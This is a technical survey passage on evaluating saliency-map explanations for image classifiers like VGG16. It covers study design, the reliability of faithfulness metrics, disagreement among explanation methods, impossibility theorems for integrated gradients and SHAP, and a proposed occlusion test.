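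Even if a language model's judgments agreed more closely with people's, they would not show whether an explanation is correct, because a judge who sees only the input, the prediction and the explanation cannot check what the network used. With the husky classifier that relied on snow, for example, a person and a language model might agree that a map highlighting the muzzle is correct, and both be wrong. *AttributionLab* describes this as confirmation bias. It also describes the opposite case, where the network uses the object but the map highlights something else, and people may blame the network for an error in the map.

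A language model could be more useful as a participant. It could be shown example photographs with their maps and then predict how VGG16 classifies new photographs, as the people in Colin's study did. Researchers could compare its predictions with VGG16's output, so its preferences among explanations would not affect the result. Accurate predictions would still show only that the maps help that language model, and people might interpret the maps differently.

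### What a sound study needs

A study of VGG16 should first specify the question that the map is meant to answer. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) distinguish "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" and from the broader "Why dog?". A map that highlights fur texture might help answer the second question but be irrelevant to the third. If participants have one question in mind and the map was made to address another, a good method will look useless.

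Studies should ask participants questions whose answers researchers can mark as right or wrong, such as what VGG16 will do when someone covers the dog's head in a photo. Ratings are less reliable. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises *HIVE* for asking people to rate vague qualities on a fine-grained scale, because opinions on these qualities differ greatly. If a study does measure trust, it should report trust in right and wrong predictions separately, since a map that raises both equally does not help people tell them apart.

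The choice of control groups matters most. One group should see no map, and another a map that highlights the main object without using VGG16. A third could see maps from a VGG16 with random weights, made by the same method and drawn in the same colours. If the real maps help no more than these control maps, their benefit doesn't come from what VGG16 has learned. Each person should be in only one group. Colin and colleagues warn that if the same people see the same images first without explanations and then with them, the effect of practice can be mistaken for a benefit of the explanations. They also hide the maps during the final test, because people could work out the prediction from a map without having learned anything about the network.

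The photographs should be a random sample that includes enough of the network's mistakes, and there should be enough participants. In the study by Alqaraawi and colleagues, the maps improved people's scores by about half a standard deviation. A study needs about 64 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, but theirs had 32 with maps and 32 without. More photographs make each person's score more precise, but they can't replace more participants, because people differ in how they read a map.

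## Whether the tests agree, and how to choose among them

Grad-CAM does well in the pointing game, and its maps change when researchers randomize the network's weights, but it highlights pixels that cannot affect the output. Guided backpropagation helped crowd workers tell VGG16 from a worse network, even though it produces nearly the same map for every class. Because the tests disagree, anyone who wants one verdict on a method has to decide which tests to trust, so some researchers have started evaluating the tests themselves. *Saliency Maps* ends by calling for more of that work and no more new methods.

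### Are faithfulness scores consistent?

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed their approach from psychological testing, where a test is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure and reliable if its results are consistent. Researchers can check a faithfulness score's reliability without a list of the truly relevant pixels, which they would need to check its validity. A score must be reliable to be valid, but reliability isn't enough, because a score may consistently measure the wrong thing.

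They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and made maps of all 10,000 test images with four methods: vanilla gradient, gradient times input, a version of SHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP that gives only positive values. An edge detector served as a control. They scored the maps in three ways: by removing the most relevant pixels first, by removing the least relevant first, and by changing one pixel at a time and correlating the effects with the map's values. They computed each score twice, once replacing pixels with the average colour and once with random colours.

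They then asked whether different images put the methods in the same order, which they measured with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, and without the edge detector it was 0.37. The lowest was 0.04, for changing one pixel at a time.

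Averages hide this inconsistency. Suppose method A beats method B on 60% of 10,000 images. The standard error is half a percentage point, so A clearly leads overall. But B still has the better map for 40% of the images, which matters to a user with only one photograph.

The order of removal also reversed the ranking. When removed pixels were replaced with the average colour, gradient times input ranked first if the most relevant pixels were removed first, and last if the least relevant were removed first. The edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, ranked first when the least relevant pixels were removed first. It gives low scores to large plain areas, so these areas are removed first, and replacing them with the average colour destroys little information. Tomsett and colleagues advise anyone who proposes a score to look for ways like this to trick it. Their results come from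 one small network, and they present them as an illustration that scores can be unreliable, not as proof that they always are. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) reuses two of their reliability checks.

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, turned the idea into a software library called MetaQuantus. It alters the photograph or the network's weights in two ways. Small changes leave the prediction as it was, so the scores and the ranking of the methods should stay about the same. Large changes alter the predicted class, so the scores should differ and get worse. The library averages four results, each between 0 and 1, into an overall mark. These are some of the ImageNet results, with ranges that cover changes to the photograph and to the weights:

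| Test | Overall mark | Share of methods that keep their rank after small changes | Share of scores that get worse after large changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping | 0.698 | 0.71–0.72 | 0.57–0.86 |
| Weight randomization | 0.697 | 0.95–0.97 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Stability under slight noise | 0.610 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.02–0.45 |
| Pointing game | 0.537 | 0.90–0.94 | 0.03–0.20 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.480 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.47–0.55 |

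(Faithfulness correlation compares the map's total score for random sets of pixels with the effect of removing them.)

The ranking on ImageNet included only three saliency methods. Shuffling three methods at random would leave each in the same place a third of the time, and the faithfulness correlation did no better than that. Pixel flipping ranked the methods much more consistently, although both tests are supposed to measure faithfulness.

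The pointing game's low figures in the last column are harder to interpret. Hedström and colleagues suggest that when an object fills much of the photograph, even a scattered map will hit it. The pointing game also records only hits and misses, so ties are common, and MetaQuantus doesn't count a tie as getting worse.

The requirement that scores get worse after a large change is questionable when the change is to the network's weights. A perfectly faithful method would explain the damaged network as well as the original, so a valid test of faithfulness should give the method the same score on both. MetaQuantus would give that test a lower score for doing so. The MetaQuantus paper warns that a reliable test is not necessarily valid, and it advises against relying on one kind of test. Its experiments used several kinds of network, but not VGG16.

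Newer work examines settings within the tests. Many scores use only a map's highest-valued pixels, such as the top 10%. *Unpacking the Evaluators* (2026) varies that threshold for Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and plain gradient maps on artificial data, and records the share of thresholds over which a score stays level. It then divides all the combinations into thirds and labels their stability low, medium or high. Because these labels are relative, roughly a third of the combinations would get "low" even if all were quite stable.

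### What people do when methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared mostly about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Nearly all thought the raw scores of different methods were not comparable.

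The researchers then measured disagreement on several kinds of data, including 1,449 photographs classified by ResNet-18. LIME and a version of SHAP ranked the segments of a photograph very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of only 0.001 when compared pixel by pixel.

Both numbers can mislead. LIME and SHAP scored the same ready-made segments by covering them, so their shared design could give both the same errors. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad measure different things, so their maps could differ and both be right. Ranking every pixel also gives a lot of weight to the order of thousands of pixels that hardly matter.

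In a second study, 25 people from universities and companies compared pairs of explanations for a network that predicted a defendant's risk of reoffending from seven facts. When they saw a disagreement, they chose SHAP 66.7% of the time it was an option and gradient times input 7.0% of the time. The most common reasons were that a method had better theory or a newer paper behind it (33%) and that its explanation matched their intuition (32%). Fourteen participants said they met such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them resolved the disagreements with a personal rule (such as preferring well-documented software), five had no way to resolve them, and two measured something like faithfulness.

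*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that explanation methods agree more. This may produce networks that are easier to explain, but it can't show which map of an existing VGG16 was right. Agreement alone is also weak evidence that maps are right, since guided backpropagation and DeconvNet are both insensitive to the class on VGG16.

### A theorem about integrated gradients and SHAP

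A mathematical guarantee would help if no test is fully trustworthy, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that one popular kind of guarantee is of little use for some common questions.

Their theorem covers every method that is both complete (its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline) and linear. Linearity means that if a network adds up separate functions of each pixel, a pixel's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem applies only if the family of networks is flexible enough to include simple piecewise linear functions, which ReLU networks of reasonable size can represent. The baseline must also lie outside the range of pixel values the user is asking about.

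One pixel is enough to show the problem. Let its value v be 0.8 and its baseline 0:

| Output as a function of v | Score of the pixel | Effect of raising v slightly |
|---|---|---|
| v | 0.8 | Output rises |
| 2v up to v = 0.4, then constant | 0.8 | No change |
| 3v up to v = 0.4, then 1.6 − v | 0.8 | Output falls |

All three functions go from 0 at the baseline to 0.8 at the actual value, so completeness requires a score of 0.8 for each. That score doesn't show whether brightening the pixel would raise, lower or not change the function's output.

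Bilodeau and colleagues show that this happens in general. Whichever two kinds of local behaviour the user wants to tell apart, the family contains networks that behave in each way and get the same score. For any rule for reading the scores, it follows that

guaranteed rate of correct detections ≤ worst-case rate of false alarms

This is no better than chance. A user therefore can't safely assume that increasing the value of a pixel with a positive score raises the output, or that a pixel with a score of zero has no effect.

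The theorem is about guarantees across a whole family of networks. Integrated gradients may still be useful on VGG16 as trained, because training might favour networks for which the scores happen to be informative. The scores may also be correct as shares of the difference from the baseline, but they don't measure the effect of small changes to the image.

The vanilla gradient is not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. It distinguishes the three functions in the table. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always detects whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a pixel, but this guarantee doesn't extend to larger changes.

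They also ran experiments on three sets of small images, with ten networks for each set. They changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range and asked whether the output was sensitive to the change, and whether raising or lowering the pixel increased the output. Integrated gradients, SHAP, the vanilla gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME all did about as well as guessing. On tables of data, the vanilla gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. People who look at heat maps rarely ask about single pixels, but the theorem extends to groups of features.

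One can still test directly whether a pixel matters within some range, by trying random values in that range and checking whether the network's output changes. In an example from Bilodeau and colleagues, the output never changes faster than the input, and the test has to detect whether changing ten pixels by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 evaluations give a detection rate above 90% with no false alarms. By the same formula, a single pixel needs only five evaluations. The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this works only for narrow questions. A very narrow question, such as whether the logit falls if a given region turns grey, takes one evaluation.

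### Three views on choosing a method

One view is that several imperfect tests can still rank methods, since their errors may partly cancel. Some of the best support comes from Nourelahi and colleagues, who compared methods by the pointing game, a box test, insertion and deletion. When scores were averaged over ten networks, Grad-CAM and RISE were among the top three on every test. The researchers recommend Grad-CAM, which took 34 milliseconds per image, compared with about 8.5 seconds for RISE.

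In the same study, the two location tests correlated strongly with each other (0.82) but hardly at all with insertion and deletion (−0.10 to 0.18), so including more or fewer location tests could change which method wins. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues treat the two groups as complementary because locating the object and being faithful to the model are different properties. They leave out average drop, the score used in the SS-CAM study, because of a flaw that other researchers identified in 2024. A worse problem is that combining tests doesn't cancel errors they share. Grad-CAM and RISE both produce smooth maps, and smoothness itself can improve insertion scores.

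Others hold that a method can be judged only for a stated use. Bilodeau and colleagues base this view on their theorem, while Elisha and colleagues start from users' questions and object that existing faithfulness scores ignore which alternative class the user has in mind and how broad the question is. This view fits the evidence better, but it gives no general ranking, and every new use needs a new test. It also raises the question of why anyone needs the map if a direct test can give the answer. The best reply is that a photograph has far too many regions to test them all, and a map can suggest where to start.

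The third view is that researchers should build interpretable networks instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for this in 2019, at least for high-stakes decisions, because an explanation that matched the original model perfectly would make the model unnecessary. Krishna and colleagues give the usual reply, that complex networks are often more accurate. Some designs fall in between, such as the networks with a single fully connected layer for which HiResCAM is exact, although what each cell responded to is still unclear. An interpretable replacement would explain only its own predictions, so it would not help someone explain a prediction that VGG16 has already made.

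### A proposed test of the octopus map

The following procedure applies the direct approach to VGG16's "eel" label for the photograph of an octopus. It tests SmoothGrad's map, which mostly highlights the animal. The procedure is a proposal without results, and the outcomes mentioned are invented.

"Why eel?" is too vague to test. A better question is which region gives "eel" its lead over VGG16's second-ranked class, measured as the difference between their logits. With "eel" at 70% and the second class at, say, 10%, the lead would be the natural logarithm of 70 ÷ 10, or about 1.9. The map should explain this lead and keep the signs of its scores. The tester then divides the photograph into 196 squares of 16 × 16 pixels, adds up the map's scores in each, and marks the 20 squares with the highest totals, about 10% of the image. The prediction is that covering these squares will shrink the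 lead more than covering other places. If a map yields no such prediction, that counts against using it for this question.

Comparing maps for different classes can show how much a method depends on the class it is explaining. Here, the comparison would use separate maps for the logits of "eel", of the runner-up and of "coral reef", which is also one of the 1,000 classes and might draw on the sea floor. Nearly identical maps for all three would count heavily against the method. Similar maps for "eel" and the runner-up alone would count less, because two kinds of sea creature may share evidence. Poolpol and colleagues show that methods differ in how much they depend on the class. When they averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes of their breast scans, using absolute gradients, its lead over a random order in the deletion test fell from 0.176 to 0.037. HiResCAM's lead hardly changed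 (0.095 and 0.091).

**Randomizing the weights** means making 20 copies of VGG16 with random weights, explaining the same two logits in each, and marking the top 20 squares again. Some resemblance between these maps and the real one is normal. It would count against the real map if the regions from the random copies predicted the trained network's behaviour as well as the real region did, which the next step can measure.

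One test covers the 20 marked squares with the average colour, then with a heavy blur, and records the logits of the top class and the runner-up each time. The map fails if the top class's lead shrinks with neither filling, even though duplicated evidence might explain the result. If the lead shrinks with the average colour but not with the blur, the grey patches themselves may have caused the drop, so the map gains no clear support. The test records both logits because the lead can also shrink when the runner-up's logit rises, perhaps because the octopus was hiding evidence for that class.

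**To compare the marked region with random ones**, the user shifts, turns or mirrors it to get 99 others with the same area and shape, and covers each with both fillings. If two of the 99 shrink the lead at least as much as the marked region, the p-value is 3/100. If 30 do, it is 31/100, and the user has learned little from the map. Most random regions will fall on the sea floor, so a program that merely finds animals could pass. Another 99 regions should therefore each cover about as much of the octopus as the marked one does. If these shrink the lead just as much, the map has located the animal but not the part of it that mattered. With the 20 regions from the random copies, all this takes about 440 forward passes, roughly a tenth of what RISE needs for one map.

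The test should be repeated on many photographs, chosen at random before anyone looks at the maps. They should include correct predictions, ordinary mistakes and objects that VGG16 has no class for. The number of squares, the fillings and the threshold for success should stay the same throughout. With a threshold of 5%, about 10 photographs in 200 would pass by luck, so a total near 10 would count against the method as a whole. If 120 passed, the method would clearly be doing better than chance, but it would still have failed on 80. The results should include the count for each kind of photograph as well as the average, because a method that works on correct predictions may fail on mistakes like the octopus.
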